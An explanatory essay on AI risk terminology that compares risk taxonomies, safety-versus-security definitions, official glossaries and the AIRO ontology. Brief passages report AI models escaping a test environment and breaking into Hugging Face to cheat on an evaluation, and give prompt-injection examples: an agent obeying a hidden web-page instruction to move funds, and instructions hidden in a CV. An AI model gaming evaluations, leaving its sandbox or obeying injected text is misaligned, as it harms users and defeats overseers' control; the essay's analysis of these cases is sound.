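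Saeri and colleagues knew that the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories overlap. They put harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come from misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse can therefore come under either, and they concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". They also acknowledge that their taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on risks that interact. Yet in their supplement they say they chose it partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, and because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. That is hard to reconcile with their footnote in the main paper that the Repository's team did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive.

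The overlap makes it impossible to work out the overall chance of a catastrophe from the individual ratings. For dangerous capabilities and weapons alone, the panel's averages allow a chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe is also a capabilities catastrophe, to 42.5%, if none is. Treating all 18 subdomains as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they did not assess the joint probability and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The figure of "18 of 24" also depends on how the taxonomy defines its subdomains. If the three entries in the virus example were merged, it would be 16 of 22.

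A more basic problem is that the experts scored causes by opposite rules. One wrote that they gave lack of transparency a low score because "follow-on risks" captured its effects better. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, especially through racing between developers, which has its own entry. Saeri and colleagues published only a selection of the comments, so it is unclear how many experts followed each rule. They do not report telling the panel which rule to use.

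In the screening-tool example, an expert who includes later effects would give unrepresentative data an expected loss of 5, while one who counts those effects only under the entry for lost jobs would give it 0. Their scores would differ even if they agreed on every probability, and the average of 2.5 would not reflect either expert's view.

Some experts also seem to have put harms under the wrong entry. One justified a score for dangerous capabilities by citing casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine, which fit better under weapons. Another justified a score for false information by citing the cost of scams in Australia. But fraud has its own entry, and the definition of false information covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently. If many experts counted scams as false information, fraud may have helped put it in the top five.

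Splitting a causal chain into separate entries can also make it look less important. In another question, the experts could each choose up to three subdomains that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality. Disinformation is one cause of loss of consensus reality, so an expert worried about this chain could have chosen either entry or both. The share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 22.1% to 43.7%, and the upper end is well above the share for weapons and cyberattacks.

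Accounts of the study for a wider audience blur the stages further. *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, from MIT's business school, tells businesses to be aware of "threats like competitive pressure and dangerous AI capabilities". It also explains that advanced capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or the centralising of power. This is a reasonable description of how the harm might come about, but the survey lists all three routes separately, so the top entry includes parts of several others.

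The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreports a survey as finding that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The survey's 21.5% figure is the panel's average estimate of the chance that dangerous capabilities will lead to catastrophe by 2030. Coincidentally, 21.6% of the experts chose dangerous capabilities as one of their top concerns, but the survey did not ask whether AI could develop them.

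Ranking a cause against an effect can still make sense. Someone deciding where to intervene could ask how much harm would disappear if each entry were removed, as in the comparison between better data and a more careful recruiter. The amounts would overlap, so she could rank them but not add them up. Saeri and colleagues asked more loosely about the harm from each risk, and they note that they did not study which safeguards would work. Their results are good evidence that the panel was worried about all five of the top subdomains, but much weaker evidence about which to tackle first.

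### Which gaps on Reddit are real?

Two lists can cover the same problem without sharing an entry. For example, one list of what could go wrong with a screening tool might contain "unrepresentative data" and "biased rankings", while another list for the same tool contains only "lost jobs". A reader who compares them name by name will find three gaps.

The Reddit study makes it possible to test how often this happens. Two of its researchers independently judged whether their taxonomy covered each of the Repository's 24 subdomains, agreed on 21 and settled the rest by discussion. They found that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three. Rowe and colleagues attribute the gaps to Reddit's focus on everyday individual experience. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing. The table sorts their results by stage, which they did not do.

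| Stage of the subdomain | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Event | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| No clear stage | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the eight partial matches are sources, as one would expect if people on Reddit mostly described the later parts of a chain. But the numbers are small, and the Reddit taxonomy includes items other than harms, such as software bugs, prompt injection and exaggerated claims by vendors. The individual cases are more informative than this count.

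The apparent gap for competitive dynamics is largely false. The researchers' only match was misleading claims about what AI products can do. People hurt by a rushed product will usually complain about the product, because they can't see the race that led to its release. One of the Delphi experts considered competitive dynamics a major factor in a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A Reddit post about the same death would go under mental health crises and self-harm. Both lists cover the case, one under a possible cause and the other under the harm. Lack of transparency is similar, since its partial matches include wrongful account bans and unexpected bills, which people may suffer when they can't find out how a system reached a decision.

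In the Repository, governance failure means regulation that fails to keep up with AI. Its partial match on Reddit is "platform governance", which covers mistaken content moderation, account bans and the lack of human customer support. The two share little except the word "governance", so even "partly covered" seems to overstate the overlap.

Other gaps look real. The Reddit taxonomy covers cyberattacks but not weapons development, which few people have encountered themselves. It also omits power centralisation and environmental harm, and stage can't explain their absence because both are harms. Rowe and colleagues found some posts about them, but too few for a category. They suggest, more plausibly, that people struggle to connect harms on this scale to a particular AI product. But the Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from each above 10% even with new safeguards, although only 34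 experts rated environmental harm. Few posts about a harm are therefore weak evidence that it is minor.

There are gaps in the other direction too. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed for the grief people feel when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The Repository does include emotional dependence on AI, as part of over-reliance. Dependence is the vulnerability, and grief is a harm that can follow when the model is withdrawn, so the gap exists partly because the two belong to different stages of the same process. Even so, a company that had read only about over-reliance might not think to give users notice before retiring a model.

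A reviewer who finds an entry missing from one list should therefore check whether that list includes the entry's causes or effects before calling it an omission. Recorded mappings between frameworks can make this check easier.

### When a mixed list is good enough

Many people use these lists only to avoid forgetting something, and overlapping entries are fine for that purpose. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a taxonomy that deliberately allows some overlap between its categories, because real AI risks are interconnected and often don't fit neatly into one category. Assessors use it to think of hazards for a particular system, and can turn to the Repository for more ideas.

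At this point a duplicate takes up a few minutes, while an omission could leave a serious hazard unexamined. Duplicates can even help, because an assessor who doesn't think of biased rankings when she reads "training data" may think of them when she gets to "discrimination".

A mixed list is therefore adequate for brainstorming, deciding what an assessment should cover and checking a draft for omissions. It is also adequate for finding research on a topic, as long as the reader searches under both causes and effects. These uses only require that somebody look into each entry.

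A list that mixes causes, hazards and harms is not adequate for calculating a total, dividing a budget, ranking priorities or measuring how complete a framework is. Before doing any of these, the assessor has to work out which entries belong to the same causal chain. The employer with the screening tool could replace its three entries with one: unrepresentative data may lead to biased rankings and then to lost jobs, with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 100. The expected loss would be 5, and the employer could still intervene on the data or the rankings.

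## Does the choice of word affect safety assessments and accountability?

Confusing "risk", "harm", "hazard" and "threat" can weaken a safety assessment, even one that involves no counting or ranking, because each word comes with its own methods. An assessor who looks for threats when she should look for hazards may work carefully and still miss the main danger. Critics also argue that talk of "risk" helps companies avoid responsibility for harm, but they support this with examples rather than measurements.

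### Which side needs protecting?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably and then misapply the methods that go with them. Hazard analysis is one of the main tools safety engineers use to stop a system from harming the people and things around it, whereas security specialists use threat modelling to stop attackers and other outside forces from harming the system.

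Suppose an assessor carries out threat modelling on the hiring tool that ranks qualified women below equally qualified men. She asks who might attack it and how, and finds that an applicant could hide instructions in a CV. Fixing this and every similar weakness wouldn't help the women, because the tool is biased even when nobody attacks it. In a hazard analysis, she would ask how the tool could hurt applicants, so she should find the bias. The analysis could also cover the hidden instructions, since Khlaaf treats a threat as a possible type of hazard. Khlaaf therefore thinks a safety assessment can often include threat modelling, but that threat modelling alone is a poor way to look for harms.

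Scoring methods cause similar problems. Khlaaf criticises proposals to pay outsiders for reporting harmful AI behaviour and then rank the reports with DREAD, a security scoring scheme. DREAD scores flaws partly by how easily an attacker could exploit them, which makes little sense for a bias that operates without an attacker. She also objects to borrowing failure mode and effects analysis from hardware engineering. Hardware parts wear out at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software usually fails because of its design.

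Khlaaf gives an example that separates a hazard from its risk. The hazard is that a language model generates biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rates the severity as "critical", because the text could cause physical or mental injuries to several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Her risk table, which draws on a US military standard, gives this combination the code 2C. If a filter made the biased text rare enough to count as "remote", the code would change to 2D, but the hazard would be the same.

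The example doesn't make clear whether the likelihood refers to the biased text or to the injuries. Khlaaf describes risk in terms of the hazard becoming reality, while Guide 51 uses the probability of harm. If 1 in 100 answers were biased and 1 in 1,000 of those led to an injury, the likelihood would be 1 in 100 for biased text and 1 in 100,000 for injuries.

Khlaaf warns that borrowed terms can create a false sense of safety by implying rigour that the assessment may lack. Her position paper does not document a case of this happening. Her point about methods doesn't depend on such a case, because anyone can check what a threat model is designed to find.

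### Where safety ends and security begins

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead separate the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. They use an example to show that a defence against accidental changes to a message can fail against deliberate ones. If noise might garble Alice's message to Bob, she can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob can repeat the calculation to see whether anything has changed. But an adversary who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so to detect deliberate changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key.

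Khlaaf's test and Lin and colleagues' test often give the same answer, but they can differ on misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write scam emails, and it does. This is a safety problem by Khlaaf's test, because the system harms people outside it. Lin and colleagues would treat it as a security problem because the fraudster intends harm. However, their formal definition covers attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and the fraudster may not have attacked any of these.

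Inconsistent definitions could leave a company with problems that no team handles, such as a fraudster using its AI system to run a scam. If the safety team sorts problems by intent, it will leave him to the security team because he is malicious. But if the security team only handles attacks on the company's system, it will leave him to the safety team. Nobody would deal with the scam, even though both teams would be following a published definition.

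*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this gap by using "safety" as the umbrella term for preventing harm, whether accidental or deliberate. The framework, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, covers AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or moving money. In one example, an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to transfer funds and follows it, and its user loses money.

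CVSS, the usual scoring system for software vulnerabilities, rates the severity of a weakness, such as one that lets an unwanted instruction into an agent. Ghosh and colleagues consider this insufficient for agents because a weakness in one component can lead to harm several steps later. They therefore link vulnerabilities and threats to the harms that may follow.

The table applies the three approaches to the same cases.

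| Case | Khlaaf | Lin and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks women lower, with no attacker | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An attacker corrupts the tool's training data to make it biased | Security, leading to a safety hazard | Security, leading to a safety failure | Security failure, leading to a safety harm |
| A fraudster asks a chatbot for scam emails | Safety | Security, though the formal definition may not cover it | Safety, as the umbrella term |

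Ghosh and colleagues' links are useful, but their labels are inconsistent. They define harm as a negative impact that has happened, yet one of their "safety harms" is an agent gaining access to protected data, which may not have hurt anyone yet. They also say they will use their definitions consistently, but a few pages later they say they will use the safety and security terms interchangeably. They released more than 10,000 records of runs of an AI research assistant, many of them under attack, with and without defences. These records can help show whether the defences work, but not whether the vocabulary helps assessors find more problems.

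### When does a wrong goal become a hazard?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently adopted the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask what should count as a hazardous event in a safety case for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models.

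They suggest that Guide 51's "hazardous event" is roughly what AI alignment researchers call a "threat model". This use of the term adds to the confusion Khlaaf describes, because a threat model in security covers how somebody could attack the system, while in alignment research it often covers how the system itself could hurt people.

Some researchers restrict safety cases to catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question this restriction using the example of a model whose developers have given it the wrong goal. They ask who would decide when the wrong goal counts as a hazardous event, and whether it does so only once it could cause billions in damage, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming.

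Under Guide 51's definitions, a wrong goal that could cause harm is a hazard however small the harm, because severity is part of the definition of risk. A severity threshold is a reasonable way to decide which risks to deal with first. But if the threshold is part of the definition of a hazard, assessors will exclude lesser harms before estimating how likely they are. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which could cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe.

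The paper's example treats a model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a hazardous event, but a capability is closer to a hazard. The event would be the model giving somebody workable instructions. The difference affects when developers can act, because they can limit a capability during training but can block the instructions only once the model is running.

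Feakins and colleagues want developers to act early. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests shortly before release, and point out that aircraft safety comes from engineering decisions throughout development rather than from passing tests. For weapons, they suggest that a developer first address the dangerous material in the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards and record the risk that remains.

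Feakins and colleagues also found an apparent misunderstanding of the term "safety case". Bowen and colleagues had written that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case, whereas in military practice safety evaluation continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues think the way AI researchers use the term may have caused the mistake. Even if it did, the mistake was in a research paper and doesn't show that the wording led anyone to release a dangerous system.

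In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety terms with weaker versions. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, referred to a target set on the basis of a safety case, whereas a safety case traditionally shows that a system meets an existing target. For nuclear power, for instance, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that if developers set such targets themselves, they also decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that this decision belongs to democratic institutions.

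Some critics warn that officials could approve unsafe military systems because the paperwork uses familiar words. Their main example is a US Defense Department task force that evaluated models by their capabilities instead of using established safety methods. The example shows that the department chose a different method, but not that it did so because of the vocabulary.

### Does "risk" protect companies?

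The op-ed by Pownall and Kanayama makes a more political argument, that a focus on risk lets corporations "deflect accountability" by presenting existing damage as speculative. For example, the pharmacy whose chatbot put a customer in hospital might announce that its chatbot "may give inaccurate medical information". The argument is plausible, but the op-ed has no data on how often companies do this or whether it works. Its clearest example of bad terminology is Microsoft calling inadequate fail-safes a harm, which does not show a company avoiding the word.

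Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that naming a risk is a choice that affects which harms get priority and who has to answer for them. One of their examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation described several human design decisions that contributed but treated governance as outside its scope. OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May.

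A risk register could record the attack as "rogue agent" or as "poorly isolated test environment". Both are part of the same causal chain, but the second name points more directly to the people who set up the test. However, the investigators still described the human decisions behind the attack, despite the headlines about a rogue agent.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* predicts that, on its current path, AI risk management will produce technical procedures that suit large companies but don't reduce harm enough. This is a criticism of how companies manage risk more than of the word "risk".

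The case for keeping terms that cover possible future harm, such as "risk" and "hazard", is strong. The company with the biased hiring tool has not used it, so nobody has lost an interview because of it yet. If the law dealt only with harm that had already happened, regulators would have to wait until a woman lost one. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before anyone gets hurt, and if they can't, they reduce the risk.

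Talking about risk can also make responsibility clearer. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case records what developers did to reduce the risk. After an accident, investigators can use that record to find out who knew about the risk and accepted it. Pownall and Kanayama also support prevention, calling for a "dual focus" on present harms and future risks. Accountability depends on whether somebody has duties both before and after the harm, and changing the vocabulary can't create those duties.

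Warnings about the future are also easy to ignore. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, recalls that in 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely. His audience largely dismissed him, three years before the financial crisis. Parra-Orlandoni thinks Rajan made a careful argument about risk but people heard only a prophecy of danger. That may be right, but one episode can't show that they would have listened to calmer wording.

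### Should safety cover psychological and systemic harm?

The meaning of "harm" also determines what a safety assessment covers. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) want AI safety to include psychological harm but not systemic harm, by which they mean widespread damage to communities, institutions or ecosystems. They cite as one precedent the UK's Online Safety Act, which defines harm as "physical or psychological". They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A chatbot that frustrates its users would therefore cause harm, but it could still be safe if the risk was acceptable.

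They show how an assessor could include such harm by using a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In their example, the event is abusive output from a chatbot. One cause is poor monitoring, and the consequences are minor and major psychological harms. More adversarial testing could help prevent the event, and limits on how much people use the chatbot could reduce the harm.

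They think this approach would fail for systemic harms, which develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also worry that "safety" would come to mean the absence of anything bad. They propose placing social, political and economic harms under "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safe AI.

The practical objection is convincing for something like the erosion of democracy, but less so for discrimination, which they also class as systemic. An auditor can compare how often a hiring tool shortlists equally qualified men and women, which is probably easier than measuring distress. Their proposal would still exclude an interview lost to discrimination from the scope of safety, even though the AI Act's risk rules cover it.

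Others want a wider definition of safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include bias, surveillance and economic harm alongside catastrophes, and rejects the idea that it is simply a branch of safety engineering. Lin and colleagues also include systemic harm in their account of safety. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing frameworks cover emotional harms narrowly or not at all, and that assessors need to consider effects that accumulate over time or change people's relationships. These effects would be hard to show in a bow-tie diagram, because there may be no single event to put in the middle.

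Part of the dispute is about what counts as part of the system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* asks whether air pollution is a car safety issue. The answer depends on whether the assessor considers only the car and its collisions or also the air that people near the road breathe.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the harm in reported AI incidents. It uses ten categories from CSET and adds three, including psychological harm and epistemic harm. Because it rates one incident at a time, it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation. A policymaker who relied on the incident counts could underestimate such harms.

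### Measured effects

Some evidence suggests that the way people describe AI's dangers affects public reactions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But the test compared different topics, so it can't show whether people would blame a company more if they read "harm" instead of "risk".

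In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined which harms researchers discuss as safety issues. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The definitions partly explain this gap, because each paper could have only one main class and discrimination was included in the definition of ethics but not safety. More tellingly, only three of the 254 papers focusing on race described racial harm in safety terms.

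Company policies show a similar division. Silva and Oduro report that frontier developers' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most have none for discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. The word "safety" may not have caused this omission, since companies may have decided to focus on catastrophes first and chosen the label afterwards. Either way, if a frontier model unlawfully discriminated against women on a large scale, NVIDIA's framework would require a review by an independent AI ethics committee, while most of the others would require no action.

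## Which common vocabularies have been proposed, and how do they work?

The loosest proposals for a common vocabulary are glossaries, which collect definitions, but the meanings of "risk" and "harm" remain unsettled in two official ones. Other schemes list the sources of risk separately from the harms, though the lists still contain entries that belong elsewhere. The strictest proposal is the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a machine-readable vocabulary that also specifies how sources, risks and effects on people relate to one another. AIRO separates these more clearly than the other proposals do, but it adds another definition of risk, and two careful people could use it to describe the same case differently.

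### Two official glossaries

In 2023 a group of experts defined 65 terms in the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary from the Trade and Technology Council, which the EU and the US set up in 2021 to coordinate their trade and technology policies. One test for including a term was whether it was "essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI", yet the glossary does not define risk. Risk and harm appear only in an annex of 41 pending terms, along with "incident", "misuse" and "risk control". The experts left the pending terms undefined because legislators and other institutions were still working on them. Hazard, threat and vulnerability appear in neither list.

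Leaving some words undefined was a sensible way to avoid a conflict with the legislators, but some of the glossary's definitions depend on those words. The entry on robustness refers to "unintentional harm", the entry on resilience to "naturally occurring threats", and the entry on red teams to "potential security vulnerabilities". Because the glossary doesn't define harm, readers can't use it to decide whether a lost job interview counts as one.

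The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* followed in April 2024, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. It does not define any of the five words either. The group asked outside experts for comments and received 34 contributions, but it set aside comments about pending terms, so it would not have considered a definition of harm from an outside expert.

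The group defined some terms that had been pending, including "deep fake" and "training data", whose definitions it based on the AI Act. The Act also defines risk, but the group did not use that definition, and the document does not explain why. One possible reason is that NIST, which supplied some of the American experts, had adapted its own definition of risk from ISO 31000.

The second edition also defines "harmful bias" as bias that creates negative impacts, such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes. Because this definition identifies a source by its effects, it is unclear whether the bias in the hiring tool is "harmful" before any employer has used the tool.

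A third edition is unlikely. The council last met in April 2024, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. The European Commission has since described the council as "no longer active" and announced that its online community would close on 30 September 2026.

NIST's glossary of trustworthy AI is much larger and has a different aim. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the goal is to make readers aware of the meanings in use, "not to declare one specific meaning" for each term. The glossary defines 511 terms and gives two or more definitions for 218 of them, with room for up to five per term. The definitions come mainly from standards, NIST's own publications, academic papers and textbooks, with some from dictionaries and websites.

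NIST's glossary helps readers who suspect that two documents use the same word differently. But it is not a controlled vocabulary, an agreed list with one fixed definition per term. Where a term has several definitions, two companies can choose different ones and both cite NIST. Similarly, a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis suggested that each author choose a definition of risk and explain it.

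When the compilers, Atherton and colleagues, found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used the definition of a similar term, which could blur distinctions. This may matter little for two names for the same computing technique, but it would be a bad way to define "hazard" and "threat".

NIST began work on the glossary in early 2022. It still offers the glossary as a beta spreadsheet on its glossary page and promises a final release later.

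### Separate lists for sources and harms

Defining harm clearly doesn't necessarily stop people from listing causes as harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* tries to prevent this mistake by sorting harms and risk sources separately. The paper is mainly a catalogue for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI, and the catalogue is in the public domain so that they can copy the text.

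The paper takes its definition of risk from the AI Act and its definition of a risk source from an ISO standard. The definitions come from different traditions but fit together well. Combined, they make a risk source anything that can give rise to a chance of harm, which is close to a hazard in Guide 51. A footnote in the paper therefore treats "hazard" as essentially the same concept and expresses no strong preference between the two terms.

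The list of harms has two main branches, direct harms, which result from what an AI system produces or does, and "negative externalities", which include the environmental harm from running the hardware and the exploitation of workers who make it. The paper then sorts sources along five dimensions. Three are intent, the entity responsible and the stage of development, much as in the MIT repository's Causal Taxonomy. Another is whether the problem lies in what the AI system can do or what it fails to do.

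The fifth dimension separates isolated failures from failures of a whole system. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, partly because several trading algorithms interacted badly even though each was working as intended. A list of faulty components would miss such interactions, and Leveson and Thomas raise the same objection to traditional hazard analysis.

The pharmacy chatbot shows how the two lists work together. When it invents a wrong dose, the error is unintentional, comes from an AI system and is probably an isolated failure. It also looks like an inadequacy, although the paper concedes that one could describe a model's falsehoods as a capability for writing fiction. The customer's liver damage is harder to place because the harm list has headings for dangerous content and for physical systems such as transport, but none for injury.

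The list of harms also includes cyberattacks, deepfakes and autonomous weapons, none of which is itself a loss. This is partly because the paper's definition of harm covers "a negative event or negative social development" that entails damage or loss, so a cyberattack can be a harm as well as the damage it does. The paper also took most of its categories of direct harm from two earlier lists, one of which, NIST's profile for generative AI, mixes stages. A separate list of harms can still include causes if its entries come from a mixed list.

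The AI Standards Hub, a British site about AI standards, published another attempt. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, compares ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and China's AI safety governance framework. He finds that some frameworks define risk from the organisation's point of view, and contrasts them with the product-safety approach of Guide 51 and the AI Act. He then tries to serve both groups with a table that links sources of risk to "hazards". This is a selection from it:

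| Part of the system | Some of the sources | Some of the "hazards" |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data quality; data security | Inaccurate outputs; data theft and loss |
| Algorithm and model | Lack of explainability; human errors in the design | Discriminatory outputs; lack of full control |
| Other components | Hardware failure; software failure | Information leak; disruption of operations |
| Interaction with the environment | Autonomy; misuse; social context | Damage to property; damage to health and safety |

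The right-hand column combines at least two stages. An inaccurate output is a hazard or an event, but damage to property is a harm under Guide 51, which Leone de Castris cites. He describes the table as linking sources to "specific harms" in his introduction and to "specific hazards" in his conclusion. Damage to health and safety appears only in the last row, although a hardware failure, such as the faulty sensor in the warehouse, can also injure somebody.

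A more basic limitation is that the table links groups instead of individual entries. The full row for data lists four sources and six hazards but doesn't show which source leads to which hazard. A developer who has improved data quality therefore cannot tell which of the six hazards are now less likely. Leone de Castris calls the table tentative and presents it as the first step of a larger project, so it may be unfair to expect this much detail. But tracing a harm back to its source requires a record of each separate link.

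### How AIRO connects a source to a harm

AIRO records these links. Golpayegani and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin designed it to help companies document their systems and risks under the AI Act. Like other ontologies of its type, it stores information as three-part statements in which a relation connects one thing to another.

One of their examples is Proctify, an invented program that watches students through their webcams during online exams. It raises an alarm if, for instance, a student looks away from the screen or leaves the room. In plain English, some of the statements about it are:

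- Proctify *has purpose* detecting prohibited behaviour during a test.
- Proctify *has AI subject* student.
- Proctify *has risk* inaccuracy for darker skin.
- Proctify *has risk control* bias testing.

Every record uses the same names for the relations, so a program can search thousands of records at once. A regulator could find all systems that affect students and have a risk of inaccuracy, even if each company describes the problem in its own words.

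AIRO is fairly small, with 56 classes (kinds of thing) and 61 relations. Some classes describe an AI system and its use, others describe its risks, and the relation "has risk" joins the two. A companion vocabulary called VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks) supplies 402 narrower terms, such as "student" and "education". Golpayegani and colleagues originally kept everything in one ontology, but split it because it became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. The general concepts also changed little as new laws and standards appeared, while the list of specific terms kept getting longer.

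They took most of the risk terms from ISO 31073, the vocabulary of organisational risk management, and changed several of them.

| Term | Meaning in AIRO | Change from ISO 31073 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination; hazards and threats are both kinds of risk source | None |
| Vulnerability | A property of something, such as a system or component, that makes it susceptible to a risk source | Modified wording |
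| Risk | A state of uncertainty associated with an AI system that could cause harm | New definition, without positive effects |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of a risk that affects objectives | Outcome of a risk instead of an event |
| Impact | The outcome of a consequence for people, groups, society or the environment | Separate term for effects on people and the environment |
| Risk control | A measure to detect, mitigate or eliminate sources, risks, consequences or impacts | Covers more than measures that maintain or modify risk |

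Treating hazard and threat as two kinds of risk source is a practical way to handle the overlap between ISO's definitions of the two words, because a search for risk sources finds an item whether someone labelled it a hazard or a threat.

The separate term "impact" addresses the complaint that ISO's standards protect an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act protects people. If an employer uses the biased hiring tool, it can record under "consequence" that the tool ranks qualified women too low and that the company misses good candidates. Under "impact", it can record the interviews those women lose, even if it has no objective about fairness. Whether it records them still depends on the company and the law.

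AIRO treats an impact as the outcome of a consequence, which is sometimes awkward because an organisation's losses can come after the harm to people. For example, an employer has to pay discrimination claims because women have already lost interviews. An analyst could record the claims as a further consequence, but they don't fit naturally into a sequence that ends with the impact on people.

### Uber's identity check, step by step

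Golpayegani and colleagues also modelled a real system, Uber's Real Time ID check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person using a driver's account was the registered driver. Drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contract with Uber and their driver and vehicle licences. According to reports, the check failed to verify genuine drivers, particularly people from ethnic minorities or vulnerable groups, and drivers were unfairly dismissed as a result.

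An analyst could apply AIRO's definitions to the case as follows. The labels need not match Golpayegani and colleagues' own model in every detail.

1. **Describe the use.** The domain is employment, the purpose is to confirm drivers' identities, and the capability is facial recognition. A driver is an "AI subject", because the system affects him, and also an "AI user", because he interacts with it.
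2. **Identify the risk source.** The software recognises faces from some groups less reliably. Nobody is attacking the system, so the analyst would probably choose "hazard" over "threat".
3. **State the risk.** The system may fail to recognise a genuine driver.
4. **Add the consequence.** After a second failure, Uber ends the contract of a driver who has done nothing wrong.
5. **Add the impact.** The driver loses his income, and drivers from ethnic minorities suffer discrimination.
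6. **Link the controls.** Testing the software on faces from different groups addresses the source. A human check after the second failure could prevent the dismissal, and a quick appeal could limit the loss of income.

Golpayegani and colleagues use the five concepts in the first step (domain, purpose, capability, user and subject) to decide whether the AI Act would class a system as high-risk. Uber's check would probably count as high-risk because it makes decisions that affect people's terms of work.

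The sixth step shows why AIRO widened ISO's definition of a control. A quick appeal reduces the damage from a mistaken dismissal, although it doesn't change the software or make the mistake less likely. By linking each control to the stage it affects, a company can see whether all its controls come too late to prevent the harm.

The links also help avoid counting one harm several times. In this record, inaccurate facial recognition, unfair dismissal and loss of income form one chain, and a search for any of them can lead to the others.

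But a second analyst could follow the same definitions and produce a different record.

| Term in AIRO | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Lower accuracy for some faces | Failure to recognise a genuine driver |
| Risk | Failure to recognise a genuine driver | Unfair dismissal |
| Consequence | Unfair dismissal | Uber loses a driver it wanted to keep |
| Impact | Loss of income | Loss of income |

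Both versions are reasonable. The first analyst starts with the software, and the second with what Uber's managers would notice. But a regulator who searched the consequences for unfair dismissals would find only the first record. She would need to search under several terms, as she would with an ordinary mixed list, although she could at least follow the links to the rest of the chain.

### Another definition of risk

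The two analysts can disagree partly because AIRO defines risk as "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harms, expressed through its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. Golpayegani and colleagues present this as a new definition, although the AI Act already defines risk. For other terms, they preferred the Act's definitions and turned to standards only where the Act had none.

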